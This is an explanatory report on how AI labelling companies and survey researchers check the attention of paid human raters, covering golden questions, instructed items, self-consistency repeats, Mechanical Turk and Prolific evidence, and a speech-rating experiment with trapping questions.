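Liu and colleagues tested whether high certainty means a clear answer by using a Skywork reward model to predict the recorded labels in six datasets, which covered summaries of news and Reddit posts, conversations with chatbots, safety questions and reasoning problems. In most datasets, the model matched the labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty, but it did considerably worse across all pairs. Two other reward models produced a similar pattern.

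This is good evidence that certainty picks out clearer pairs, though the test had limits. Liu and colleagues describe all six as human preference datasets, but the labels in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4. A match there shows that two AI models agree, and both could be wrong about what people prefer. Before the test, Liu and colleagues also removed some unclear pairs. They dropped ties from one dataset and, from another, pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. A company that ranks its raw data would still have such pairs in the pool.

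Experts still have pairs to check even when the model matches most of the labels. If a company has 10,000 pairs and the model matches the labels on 95% of the top tenth, either the label or the model could be wrong on the other 50 of those 1,000 pairs. If the company needs only 50 golden questions, it can take the top 50 pairs, where the model is probably more reliable, and have experts read them all.

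The experts are also there to catch mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence. A reward model that has learned from hasty raters to favour long answers could assign a high probability to response B being better in the blue-sky pair, although B contains the false claim about the sea. Without an expert's correction, raters who had spotted the error would fail that golden question.

### The problem of easy golden questions

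The two criteria conflict. The most certain pairs tend to be the easiest, so choosing them gives the golden questions a different mix of difficulty from the real work.

Liu and colleagues used two pairs of responses as golden questions in their experiment. In both pairs, a reward model trained on the same dataset gave the preferred response a probability above 0.9999. In one pair, the user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response begins by calling this a nasty strategy to avoid, while the other begins by suggesting negative comments. Raters had to choose the safer response, which they could do after reading one sentence of each.

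A weak satisficer, who only skims, could pass many tests of this kind. The following table uses invented accuracies to illustrate what can go wrong. Each rater answers either ten easy golden questions, with a pass mark of nine, or ten hard ones, with a pass mark of eight.

| Rater | Accuracy on easy pairs (invented) | Chance of passing the easy test | Accuracy on hard pairs (invented) | Chance of passing the hard test |
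| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 98% | 98% | 85% | 82% |
| Skimmer | 95% | 91% | 60% | 17% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 1% | 50% | 5% |

The easy test catches almost every coin-flipper but passes nine in ten skimmers. This is a problem because skimmers may do more damage to a reward model than coin-flippers. The hard test catches most skimmers, but it also fails 18% of careful raters.

Liu and colleagues' formulas point to the same problem. A rater who makes half an effort chooses at random on half the pairs in one model, and has blurred judgement in the other, which halves the difference between the two responses' scores. The next table shows how often each rater would choose the higher-scoring response.

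| Difference in scores | Careful rater | Half effort: coin-flipping | Half effort: blurred judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

The most certain pairs are the best golden questions if careless raters choose at random, because accuracy drops most on those pairs. They are nearly useless, however, if careless raters have blurred judgement. When the scores differ by 9.2, a probability of 0.9999, halving a rater's effort lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. The drop is largest, at about 15 percentage points, when the scores differ by about two. But even a careful rater would choose the lower-scoring response in about one in eight of those pairs, so the company would need more of them and a lower pass mark.

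Easy golden questions may be worst at catching a rater who always picks the longer response. If the reward model scores longer responses higher, then in the pairs where it is most confident, the better response will often be the longer one too. Experts would have no reason to reject these pairs, since the answers are right, and a rater who compared only the lengths would pass.

A company could instead use pairs that are clear to anyone who reads them properly but misleading to anyone who skims. It could make them using Oleson and colleagues' idea of altering labelled items. The company would take a pair in which the longer response is better, insert a factual error into its third paragraph, and have experts confirm that the shorter response is now the right choice. The blue-sky pair works in essentially this way. Careful people might still disagree about how much the error matters, so it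 would have to be serious. The company would also need pairs in which the longer response is right, or raters would learn to pick the shorter one, much as CrowdFlower's workers learned to expect "not matching".

Labelling companies give similar advice in less detail. Appen says golden questions should be hard enough to test people but easy enough for those who follow the instructions. HumanSignal recommends an entry quiz with both obvious cases and difficult borderline ones. It also recommends mixing known-answer items into the work throughout a project, because fatigue, shortcuts and changing interpretations of the instructions can lower quality after a good start.

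Appen also lets customers accept more than one answer to a golden question. If the job is to rate the mood of a tweet, for example, both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" can count as correct. This is fairer to careful raters, but accepting two answers on a five-point scale doubles the chance of passing by luck from 20% to 40%. It doesn't help with preference pairs, since every rater would pass a question that accepts both responses.

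### Checking people who are giving their own opinion

Some projects want raters to disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Raters compared four responses at a time. They were told to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value, so no choice between sensible responses could be wrong.

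The researchers avoided this problem by making three of the four responses irrelevant. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, one response was an essay, and the others might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a Mediterranean cruise. These tests have near-certain answers whatever the rater's values, but they are about as easy as golden questions can be. Someone who read only one line of each response would pass, and someone clicking at random would pass one time in four. The questions also look odd enough for raters to recognise them as tests.

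The tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in a training phase, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. Every rater had to complete ten training tasks. If most stopped there, they saw about one test each on average, so at least half of them saw fewer than two and could not have been removed under this rule. A second rule kept each group of 500 raters from moving on to the main phase until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests.

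Raters also had to explain every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. Raters could prefer any response but had to give a sensible reason. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI to write them. Across all its checks, the project removed more than 350 people.

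## Careful people who fail a check

Some of the people who fail attention checks were paying attention. In the 66 data collections that Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues analysed, 22 of the treatments had a significant effect in the expected direction among people who failed, although five had a significant effect in the opposite direction. On average, the effect among people who failed was a third as large as among those who passed. If everyone who failed was either fully attentive or completely inattentive, about a third of them were attentive. This is a rough estimate, since many people are probably somewhere in between.

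### Refusing to obey

Some people read an instructed item, understand it and choose not to follow it. Researchers often tell respondents that there are no right or wrong answers, as Rettig and Blom note, and then include an item that has a right answer. To pass the German panel's instructed item, respondents had to disagree strongly that they were attentive, whatever they thought, so attentive people had to give a false answer.

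Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, studied refusal in two web surveys. In the first, they asked people what they thought of attention checks and whether they had complied with one. Most understood why researchers use the checks, but some found them controlling or annoying. In the second, they varied the reason they gave for the check, and more people passed when the reason made sense. Most people passed, but 61% of those who failed seem to have done so deliberately.

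Other surveys found much less refusal. After the check in the German panel, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues asked people whether the previous page had contained a special request and whether they had followed it. Of those who failed the instructed item, 18% said they had deliberately ignored the request, 31% said there had been no request, and 51% wrongly said they had followed it. Since a third of the group failed, admitted refusers made up about 6% of everyone who saw the item. In the Swedish panel, only about one in ten of those who noticed the same instruction and failed said they had disobeyed it.

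All these figures rely on self-reports. People may prefer to say they refused when they had skipped the text, or that they complied when they had refused. In the German panel, people's own accounts correctly predicted their result, pass or fail, only about 70% of the time. Some of the 51% may also have misunderstood the task, since a person who ticks "Strongly agree" beside "I am an attentive person" could easily think that this is what the researcher wanted.

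The Swedish comparison of contradictory and consistent wordings is firmer evidence, because Lundmark, Silber and colleagues assigned the wording at random. On this item the pass rate was 69% with the contradiction and 94% without it, so the contradiction caused about four in five of the failures. Another item was a question about which news sites people use, with an instruction to tick two particular sites as well. Only 49% passed it, compared with 68% for a version without the contradiction.

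### Sensible reasons for a wrong answer

A bogus item contains no instruction to disobey, but people may not read it as the researcher intended. Curran and Hauser (2019) had two samples of people talk through such items aloud, including "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some people gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would have counted as careless. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants, describe some of these reasons. Some people agreed with the leprechaun statement because they were paid every two weeks. Others were unsure what "parabanjology" was, but thought it sounded interesting and didn't want to rule it out.

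*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* points out that some people gave the unexpected answer to a check item even after reading it aloud, so they cannot have failed because they didn't read it. The same paper mentions another common item, "All my friends are aliens". An immigrant to the United States whose friends are all foreign citizens could truthfully agree, since "alien" is also a legal term for a foreign citizen.

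Curran and Hauser found that people gave such justifications only occasionally, but much more often for some items than for others. Items that researchers had developed as checks tended to work better than borrowed or improvised ones. A company that invents its own absurd statements should therefore expect more false alarms, although it could find the worst items cheaply by first asking a few people to explain their answers.

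### Age, education and language

Some checks are harder for some groups than for others. Prolific gives the statement that the 1980 Olympics took place in Berlin as an example of a bad check. They took place in Moscow, but many attentive people don't know that, especially those born much later.

In November 2018, Rettig and Blom asked members of a German panel to click on the survey's logo, which required no special knowledge. The instruction came before a question about a referendum on leaving the European Union. Most earlier studies had used volunteers, students or commercial panels. Some of these found that men, younger people and people with less education failed more often, while others found no difference. Rettig and Blom found differences by age, gender and education, which are more convincing because the panel's organisers had recruited a random sample of people aged 16 to 75. Attention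 also depended closely on the length of the text.

If one group fails a check more often than another, it may be less careful, or the check may be harder for it. Education is especially likely to matter for comprehension checks, because it is correlated with understanding the material. Language could matter too, since someone working in a second language may answer a short question well but be unable to follow a long trap question. Rettig and Blom's research questions covered age, gender, education and occupation, but not first language.

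The resulting bias may be small if the groups hold fairly similar opinions. Suppose half of the careful respondents have a degree, and 5% of those with a degree and 20% of those without fail a check. Excluding everyone who fails reduces the share without a degree from 50% to 46%. If 60% of those without a degree and 40% of those with one support a policy, measured support falls from 50% to 49%.

Excluding people who fail a check can do more harm in an experiment if the check comes after the treatment. If one version of a text is harder to follow, careful people will fail more often after reading it. Excluding them leaves the researcher comparing two different kinds of people, even though the original groups were random.

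### Disagreeing with the recorded answer

The bias can be much larger with golden questions, because a rater can fail one by holding the opinion that the company is trying to measure.

Raters often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each preference pair. They counted a pair as divisive if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39% of roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref were divisive, as were 24% of roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

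The researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs to find out why people disagreed. Response length was a factor in 38% of the sampled cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Other causes included vague prompts, formatting, and different views about when a chatbot should refuse a request. Identifying the causes was somewhat subjective, and the researchers agreed only moderately, but most of the disagreements did not seem to come from carelessness.

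Careful people can fail a check when a company records one side's view as the right answer. In one pair from MultiPref, a user asks what concepts the chatbot would include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response is a refusal, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts to discuss it. Some careful people will think a game is harmless fiction, while others will want the chatbot to stay away from the subject.

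Suppose a company has 1,000 careful raters. On pairs like the video game one, 300 of them choose the helpful response 90% of the time, and the other 700 choose it 10% of the time. The company gives everyone ten golden questions and requires at least nine correct answers. Eight have clear answers, and every rater gets each of these right 98% of the time. The other two are like the video game pair, and the company has recorded the refusal as the correct answer.

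| | Before the test | After the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters who usually want an answer | 300 | 49 |
| Raters who usually want a refusal | 700 | 668 |
| Share of choices for the helpful response on similar pairs | 34% | 15% |
| Chance that two raters agree on such a pair | 55% | 74% |

The test removes 251 of the 300 people who usually want an answer, although all 300 read everything. In the Bradley–Terry model, the refusal's lead over the helpful response grows from 0.7 points to 1.7. The company may not notice a problem, because the remaining raters agree more often, which looks like better quality.

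A company may have good reasons to want refusals in such cases, but the golden question then tests whether raters know its policy. The company should explain the policy to raters who fail before it dismisses them. If the company wants to know what people prefer, it should not use the pair as a golden question.

A reward model may not filter out such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Even when most raters called a pair a tie, a Skywork model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed.

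An answer key can also be plainly wrong. If the experts miss the false claim in the blue-sky pair, the raters who spot it will fail and most of those who skim will pass.

### What happens when inconsistent raters go

A company could skip the answer key and instead remove raters whose answers seem inconsistent, but this can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent raters, who were also more lenient, reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts, according to Ghafouri and colleagues.

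That figure depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency. Raters in PluriHarms did not score the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near one means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

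A careful rater can easily have a high ratio. For example, one privacy prompt asks for examples of how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. A rater who thinks the second is much more invasive will give it a higher score, which increases the variation within the theme. A rater who gives every privacy prompt the same score will look more consistent.

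The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. The verdicts on 17 prompts differed from those of the full group when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 differed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure may combine these two counts. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half would probably change some close verdicts too, but the paper does not report that comparison.

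Demographic checks would not reveal this bias, because age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. A company could remove many lenient raters and still have much the same demographic mix. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, concludes that judgements of harm depend on people's perspectives as well as on the prompts. All its raters were in the United States and worked in English, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

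### Showing the same pair twice

A more direct test of consistency shows a rater the same pair twice and checks whether the choices match. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-consistency monitoring. It needs no recorded answer, so a rater who wants the chatbot to discuss the video game can pass by choosing that response both times.

Their model uses the same θ as the earlier one for golden questions, the share of pairs that a rater judges properly. When the rater flips a coin instead, the second choice matches the first half the time. Careful people sometimes change their minds too, so the model includes δ, the share of properly judged pairs on which the second choice is no better than a guess. Half of those guesses will match by luck, which gives a careful rater a probability of 1 − δ/2. Together, these give:

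probability that the two choices match = 1/2 + θ × (1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a rater who judges every pair properly will match 95% of the time, one who judges half of them properly will match about 73% of the time, and a pure guesser will match 50% of the time.

This formula does not include p, the probability that a careful rater picks response A, so the method can work on divisive pairs. Comparing raters with an expert works badly on such pairs. If a careful rater and the expert each have a 60% chance of picking A, they will agree 52% of the time, while a guesser will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on some pairs. In three of four datasets, the estimate was roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. They point out that a company with enough experts to do this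 could have them label the data instead.

The method's main difficulty is that the company doesn't know δ. A match rate of 75% could come from a careful rater who is often undecided (θ = 1, δ = 0.5), or from one who answers at random on half the pairs and is never undecided on the rest (θ = 0.5, δ = 0). Dismissing everyone with a low match rate would therefore penalise careful people with weak preferences.

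Careful people may judge inconsistently quite often. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, trained 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses. Each person scored the responses one by one and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Their two sets of verdicts matched only 60% of the time, about the same as the 59% agreement between two different people comparing responses in pairs. This is a harsher test than showing the same pair twice, because the format changed and people could say that neither response was better. They reversed their preference on only about 12% of pairs.

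Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater is less likely to remember the first answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and using clear cases to measure how much attentive raters normally vary. If δ is 0.1 and there are 20 repeats, a careful rater will average 19 matches and a guesser will average 10. But a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will average about 17, which is too close to 19 to distinguish them reliably from a careful rater.

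A rater who follows a fixed lazy rule, such as always clicking the left-hand response or always picking the longer one, will give the same answer every time a comparison is repeated. The model leaves this out because it assumes that careless raters choose at random. Swapping the positions of the two responses on the second showing will expose the left-clicker, who will now choose a different response. It won't expose the rater who goes by length, because the longer response is still longer after the swap. A company needs another check to catch that rater, such as a golden question in which the longer response is clearly worse.

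### Who pays for a false alarm

A researcher who excludes a careful respondent loses some data. If failing a check also means losing pay, the careful person bears most of the cost, since they have already done the work. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 45 careful people failed a check. If each had done $20 of work and the company refused to pay, they would lose $900 in total and the company would save that amount. The company would lose some good labels, but it would have little financial reason to fix the check.

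Prolific, which connects researchers with paid participants, lets researchers reject work for failed attention checks only under certain conditions. According to Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a rejection requires at least two failed checks if the study takes five minutes or longer, and one if it is shorter. An instructional manipulation check (IMC) must be easy to read, give an explicit instruction, and not rely on memory or prior knowledge. A bogus item must have no neutral option, and any answer on the correct side of the scale, however mild, counts as a pass. An item is unsuitable if someone could justify a different answer.

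Requiring two failures protects careful people well if their failures are independent. Suppose a careful person has a 5% chance of failing each of two checks, and a careless person has a 60% chance. Rejecting people for a single failure would reject 84% of the careless and about 10% of the careful. Requiring two failures would reject only 36% of the careless, but only 0.25% of the careful. The rule gives much less protection to someone who refuses on principle, because that person will probably refuse both times.

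Prolific is more lenient about misunderstanding than about inattention. Comprehension checks must come at the start of a study, before people have put in much time. Participants must be able to reread the information and have at least two chances to answer. Researchers cannot reject people who fail, but ask them to withdraw from the study instead. In *Failed attention checks*, Prolific also reminds researchers that people often skip text that looks unnecessary, and that this doesn't make their answers bad.

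According to Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?*, participants who think a rejection was unfair can message the researcher, ask Prolific to mediate or open a formal dispute. A rejected participant loses the payment, and the rejection also counts against their record.

Prolific wrote these rules with surveys in mind, and many golden questions would not meet them. The blue-sky pair requires prior knowledge, and a careful person could justify either answer to the video game pair. A company could still use the blue-sky pair to decide who needs training, or whose labels to leave out, while paying everyone for their work.

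## What payment teaches workers about checks

People who earn money from online tasks meet attention checks far more often than ordinary respondents do, and failing one can cost them money. Much of the research on these workers comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied labour for AI projects as well as for research (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*). Requesters there could approve or reject each piece of work. A worker whose task was rejected lost the payment and got a lower approval rating, the percentage of past tasks that requesters had approved. Many requesters accepted only workers with a rating of at least 95%, so a few failed checks could shut someone out of a lot of future work.

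*Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) showed that workers were also likely to take part in several related experiments. A student who joins a study or two for a psychology course has much less chance, and less reason, to learn what researchers' checks look like.

### Workers compared with students

Besides their experiments with reasoning problems, Hauser and Schwarz gave the same instructional manipulation checks (IMCs) to Mechanical Turk workers and to students at a large university in the American Midwest, in three studies published online in 2015. Everyone answered online without supervision. The workers earned 20 or 30 cents, and the students course credit. All the workers had an approval rating of at least 95% and at least 100 approved tasks, and none had done the researchers' earlier IMC tasks.

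| Check | Workers | Students | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar IMC about sports | 396, paid 30 cents | 85 | 95% | 39% |
| New IMC about personality, built the same way | 185, paid 30 cents | 245 | 96% | 26% |
| New IMC about political parties, built differently | 149, paid 20 cents | 90 | 25.5% | 2.2% |

The sports check was a version of the 2009 original in which people had to read a block of text and type "I read the instructions" in a box marked "other". Many workers had probably seen it before and could have passed from memory, so Hauser and Schwarz wrote a new check that appeared to be about personality traits. But the new check also had a large block of text and required the same phrase in the same kind of box, so a worker who had learned what an IMC looks like could have recognised it too.

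The political check was an instruction at the end of a three-sentence introduction to routine background questions. It told people to mark the first two options in the next question, which asked which political parties they strongly identified with. Those were the Citizens party and the Socialist Action party, which very few people would choose otherwise. The check had no large block of text and no box to type in. Only 38 workers and two students passed.

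Other evidence suggests that workers were good at IMCs by this time. In a replication project from 2014, 94% of Mechanical Turk workers passed the original IMC, significantly more than the supervised students at 15 of 19 North American colleges. Hauser and Schwarz found only one earlier experiment in which workers did worse than students. The researchers in that experiment had not restricted workers by country, and most of the workers were not native English speakers. Native speakers passed the English-language check 71% of the time and non-native speakers 29%, so the result may reflect language more than attention.

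### Spotting checks or reading instructions

The workers may have learned to spot checks. A long block of text above a simple question about sports is suspicious, and someone who has lost money by skipping such a block will read the next one. Or they may have learned to read instructions carefully in general, which would be more useful to a researcher.

Pass rates fell in both groups when the usual signs of an IMC disappeared, from 96% to 25.5% among the workers and from 26% to 2.2% among the students. The political check was probably just harder, so the workers' drop may not mean that many had relied on those signs. The workers still did far better than the students on this check, and they can't have done so by looking for a large block of text or a box to type in.

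The best evidence that workers had learned to read questions carefully comes from the soda question that Oppenheimer and colleagues used in 2009. Hauser and Schwarz asked it before the political check, so the check could not have affected the answers. They ranked all 239 participants by the price each offered, from lowest to highest. Workers who read that the soda came from a fancy resort ranked about 54 places higher, on average, than workers who read that it came from a run-down grocery store. Among students, the gap was about 21 places and could have been due to chance (p = 0.107). Unlike in the 2009 study, the difference between the two groups' gaps was significant (p = 0.038).

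The soda question doesn't look like an attention check, so a worker who read only suspicious passages would probably have missed where the drink came from. The result favours the idea that workers read more carefully than students. But it is only one moderately strong result, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, students offered more for the soda overall, which Hauser and Schwarz thought might reflect a difference in age.

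The soda question also shows how little the political check measured. The average gap across all workers was 54 places out of 239. If only the quarter who passed the check had noticed where the soda came from, the gap among them would have had to be about 213 places. That is barely possible, so many of the workers who failed the check must have read the soda question properly, because they had to answer it, and then skipped a routine introduction.

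Another explanation involves no learning. Hauser and Schwarz recruited only workers with good records, and workers who often fail checks don't keep good records. Hauser and Schwarz acknowledged that the gap would have been smaller without this restriction. The studies did not follow the same people over time, so they can't distinguish workers who became careful from workers who had always been careful and lasted longer on the site.

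In an experiment with 694 Mechanical Turk workers, those with high approval ratings were much less likely to fail attention checks. The experiment used three checks, including the original IMC and a question about whether people had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Among workers with an approval rating above 95%, 2.6% failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of those with lower ratings. Of the lower-rated workers, 16.4% reported having had a fatal heart attack.

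The researchers suspected that workers with good ratings already knew these checks, so they invented three new ones for a second experiment. One showed a picture of six people in an office and asked how many there were, but a long introduction told readers to answer seven. This time 20% of well-rated workers with at least 500 completed tasks failed at least one check, as did 29% of those with 100 or fewer. Familiarity had probably helped workers pass the old checks, though the new ones were also harder. One required people to mark "2" on one question, add three, and use the result to answer the next.

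Experienced workers did better than newcomers even on checks that nobody had seen before. Either they had learned something more general than the answers to particular checks, or careless workers had dropped out before reaching 500 tasks. The evidence suggests that experienced workers both read instructions more carefully and recognised common checks, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

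### Paying people to finish

Paid people are not always more attentive than unpaid ones. Shamon and Berning surveyed their two German samples in December 2014. Members of the commercial panel received €1 for completing the survey, and the volunteers received nothing. The first four rows of the table compare people who saw the same checks, each with a short explanation of its purpose. The last two rows cover everyone in each sample.

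| | Paid panel | Volunteer panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the bogus item "I was born before 1920" | 7.4% | 0% |
| Failed an instructed item | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Missed an instruction to enter "0" for one job in a list | 69.1% | 54.7% |
| Missed an instruction above the last of ten similar questions | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| Left before the end | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Questions left blank by those who finished | 2.3% | 0.8% |

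The paid panel did worse on every check. Shamon and Berning attribute this to payment attracting people who have little interest in the survey and keeping them there when they get bored. Unlike a volunteer, a panel member who leaves early loses the euro. However, differences in dropout explain little of the gap on the bogus item, because about 9% of the volunteers and 8% of the paid panel had left before it appeared.

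Panel members were paid for finishing, so they lost nothing by failing a check. On Mechanical Turk, a failed check could lead to a rejection. This difference may explain why paid people did worse than volunteers in Germany but better than students in the United States. When payment also depends on passing checks, people have a reason to look out for them as well as to reach the last page.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because Shamon and Berning compared two separate panels and did not randomly decide whom to pay. In the volunteer sample, 59% were in the top education group, compared with 20% in the paid sample, and the volunteers were six years younger on average. Shamon and Berning also cite Anduiza and Galais (2016), who surveyed the same panel six times. People who said they took part for material rewards were no more likely than others to fail a check, but everyone in that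 study received some reward.

Most people in both samples missed the checks hidden in instructions, though nearly all passed the checks in the questions. The workers in Hauser and Schwarz's last study showed a similar pattern. People who have answered many surveys may reasonably assume that they can skip an introduction and still answer the question, so a check there is a poor measure of how carefully they read the rest.

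An experiment that varies pay at random can test its effect more directly. Robertson and Yoon did this with Mechanical Turk workers in *You Get What You Pay For* and found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. Payment can therefore make people work harder, but a bonus for passing checks could also just make them better at finding the checks.

### Good records and later samples

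For a while, a good approval rating seemed to make attention checks unnecessary. In the two experiments on workers' records, checks made no detectable difference to the quality of answers from workers with good ratings. The researchers measured quality partly by how consistently people answered related questions in personality scales. They recommended selecting workers by rating and dropping the checks, to avoid annoying careful people or excluding them by mistake.

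In the second experiment, they found 537 workers with good ratings in less than two days, but only 30 with poor ratings in ten days, even after raising the pay. The approval system might have driven careless workers away, or requesters might have approved almost everything, in which case a good rating meant very little.

Later studies give more support to the second possibility. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. Of 564 such workers, 126 failed at least one of three checks. Most of them, 94, failed a check on honesty, while 31 failed one on logic and 27 failed one on time. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass various checks than Mechanical Turk workers or students.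 People on all three platforms were paid, so payment alone can't explain the difference between them.

Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". The answers to each pair should be negatively correlated, as with reverse-worded items. Most pairs were negatively correlated among 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, another recruiting platform. But in two Mechanical Turk samples, of 400 and 600 people, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated. Removing people who failed common attention checks did not solve the problem, and neither did recruiting only workers with good ratings and many completed tasks.

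This positive correlation could arise if each person gave nearly every item the same rating, because some people would then agree with both statements and others would disagree with both. Random clicking would push the correlation towards zero. Someone who gives nearly every item the same rating can still pass a check by slowing down for the one item that looks different, but Kay's results don't show that this happened. The people using the site may also have changed since Hauser and Schwarz studied it.

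Researchers are unlikely to find out by repeating the study, because Amazon announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

Simple checks are still useful in some settings, since even a check that everyone recognises can catch people who read nothing. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports that two very easy checks at the start of a survey substantially improved the validity of the answers without making the samples less representative.

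### Recognisability

Even if the most favourable explanation is correct and experienced workers do read instructions carefully, this doesn't show that they can judge a preference pair carefully. Workers can pass an IMC by finding the one sentence that tells them what to do and obeying it. The blue-sky pair has no such instruction, so the rater has to find the false claim and decide how much it matters.

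The soda question is a little closer to this work, because people have to notice a detail that nobody has pointed out. But the scenario is only a few sentences long, and people read it once. A rater may compare hundreds of pairs of long responses, and reading them all takes much more effort. Someone who reads every instruction because mistakes there lead to rejections could still skim the responses, where a mistake usually has no consequences. If workers have only learned to spot checks, passing one is even weaker evidence of how carefully they read the responses.

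When passing is worth money, what matters most is whether raters can recognise the checks. The earlier model, in which θ is the share of pairs that a rater judges properly, can show how quickly recognition undermines a test. Suppose the rater recognises a share r of the golden questions and judges all of those properly, but treats the others like any other pair. Then:

effort that the company sees = r + (1 − r) × θ

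A rater who judges only a fifth of the real work properly (θ = 0.2) but recognises half of the golden questions will appear to judge 60% of the work properly. The next table shows an extreme case, a rater who flips a coin on everything except the golden questions they recognise. The test has ten golden questions and a pass mark of nine, and a careful rater would get each question right 98% of the time. The shares of golden questions recognised are invented.

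| Share of golden questions recognised | Accuracy on golden questions | Chance of passing | Accuracy on equally clear pairs in the real work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Half | 74% | 22% | 50% |
| Four in five | 88% | 67% | 50% |
| All | 98% | 98% | 50% |

Adding more golden questions doesn't solve this problem if raters recognise the new ones just as often. It gives the company a more precise estimate of the effort raters put into golden questions, not the effort they put into the rest of their work.

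Workers can recognize a check by its form. Hauser and Schwarz's personality check had new content, but workers passed it as often as the old one, perhaps because it was built in the same way. Rewording an instructed item or an IMC may therefore do little to disguise it. Hauser and Schwarz also warned that long exposure to IMCs might make workers suspicious and lead them to interpret ordinary questions in ways the researcher did not intend.

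Golden questions blend in with the real work at first, but workers can learn to recognize them if a company keeps reusing a small set. Liu and colleagues warn that having too few leaves the system vulnerable.

When this happens, the pass rate can rise while the quality of the real work stays the same or falls. A company could look for this by mixing new golden questions with old ones of similar difficulty. If experienced raters do much better on the old questions but newcomers do equally well on both, the old ones probably no longer detect carelessness. Without the newcomers' results, the company could not rule out that the new questions were simply harder.

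## Experiments that compare check designs on paid raters

Pass rates on checks may rise without the real work improving, so comparing checks requires a separate measure of the work's quality. Three experiments on paid raters measured it by comparing online ratings with laboratory ratings, comparing repeated runs of the same task, or counting correct answers to items that were not checks.

### A voice in the recording

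Telephone engineers measure speech quality by having people listen to short recordings and rate each one from 1 to 5. In *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*, Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015) tested whether checks bring online ratings closer to laboratory ratings. They used 200 German recordings covering 50 kinds of distortion, such as background noise and gaps from lost data. Each recording had 24 laboratory ratings.

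The raters were 179 workers on Crowdee, a platform at the Technical University of Berlin for small paid tasks. They listened on headphones, practised on 12 recordings and then rated recordings in batches of five. The platform assigned each worker to one of four groups. One group had no checks, while the other three had an extra recording in every batch that contained a check, which speech researchers call a trapping question.

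The spoken-message group got an instructed item with a short appeal added. Their extra recording broke off after four seconds, and a voice announced an interruption. The voice said the Crowdee team wanted people to work conscientiously and attentively, then told the listener which answer to choose.

The other two groups heard animal noises in the extra recording. In the easy version, workers immediately named the animal they recognised, on an answer form that looked different from the usual one. In the hard version, they rated the recording as usual and had to name every animal at the end of the batch. Anyone who hadn't been listening would have needed to go back through the whole batch to find the answer.

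| Group | Correlation with laboratory scores | Typical error, in points | Kinds of distortion (of 50) where online and laboratory scores agreed within their margins of error | Batches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 | None |
| Spoken message | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 | 2 |
| Easy animal question | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 | 1 |
| Hard animal question | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 | 46 |

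Naderi and colleagues had expected the message to work best, because people may try harder if they know their work matters. They expected the hard animal question to come second, because cheating on it takes about as much effort as listening properly.

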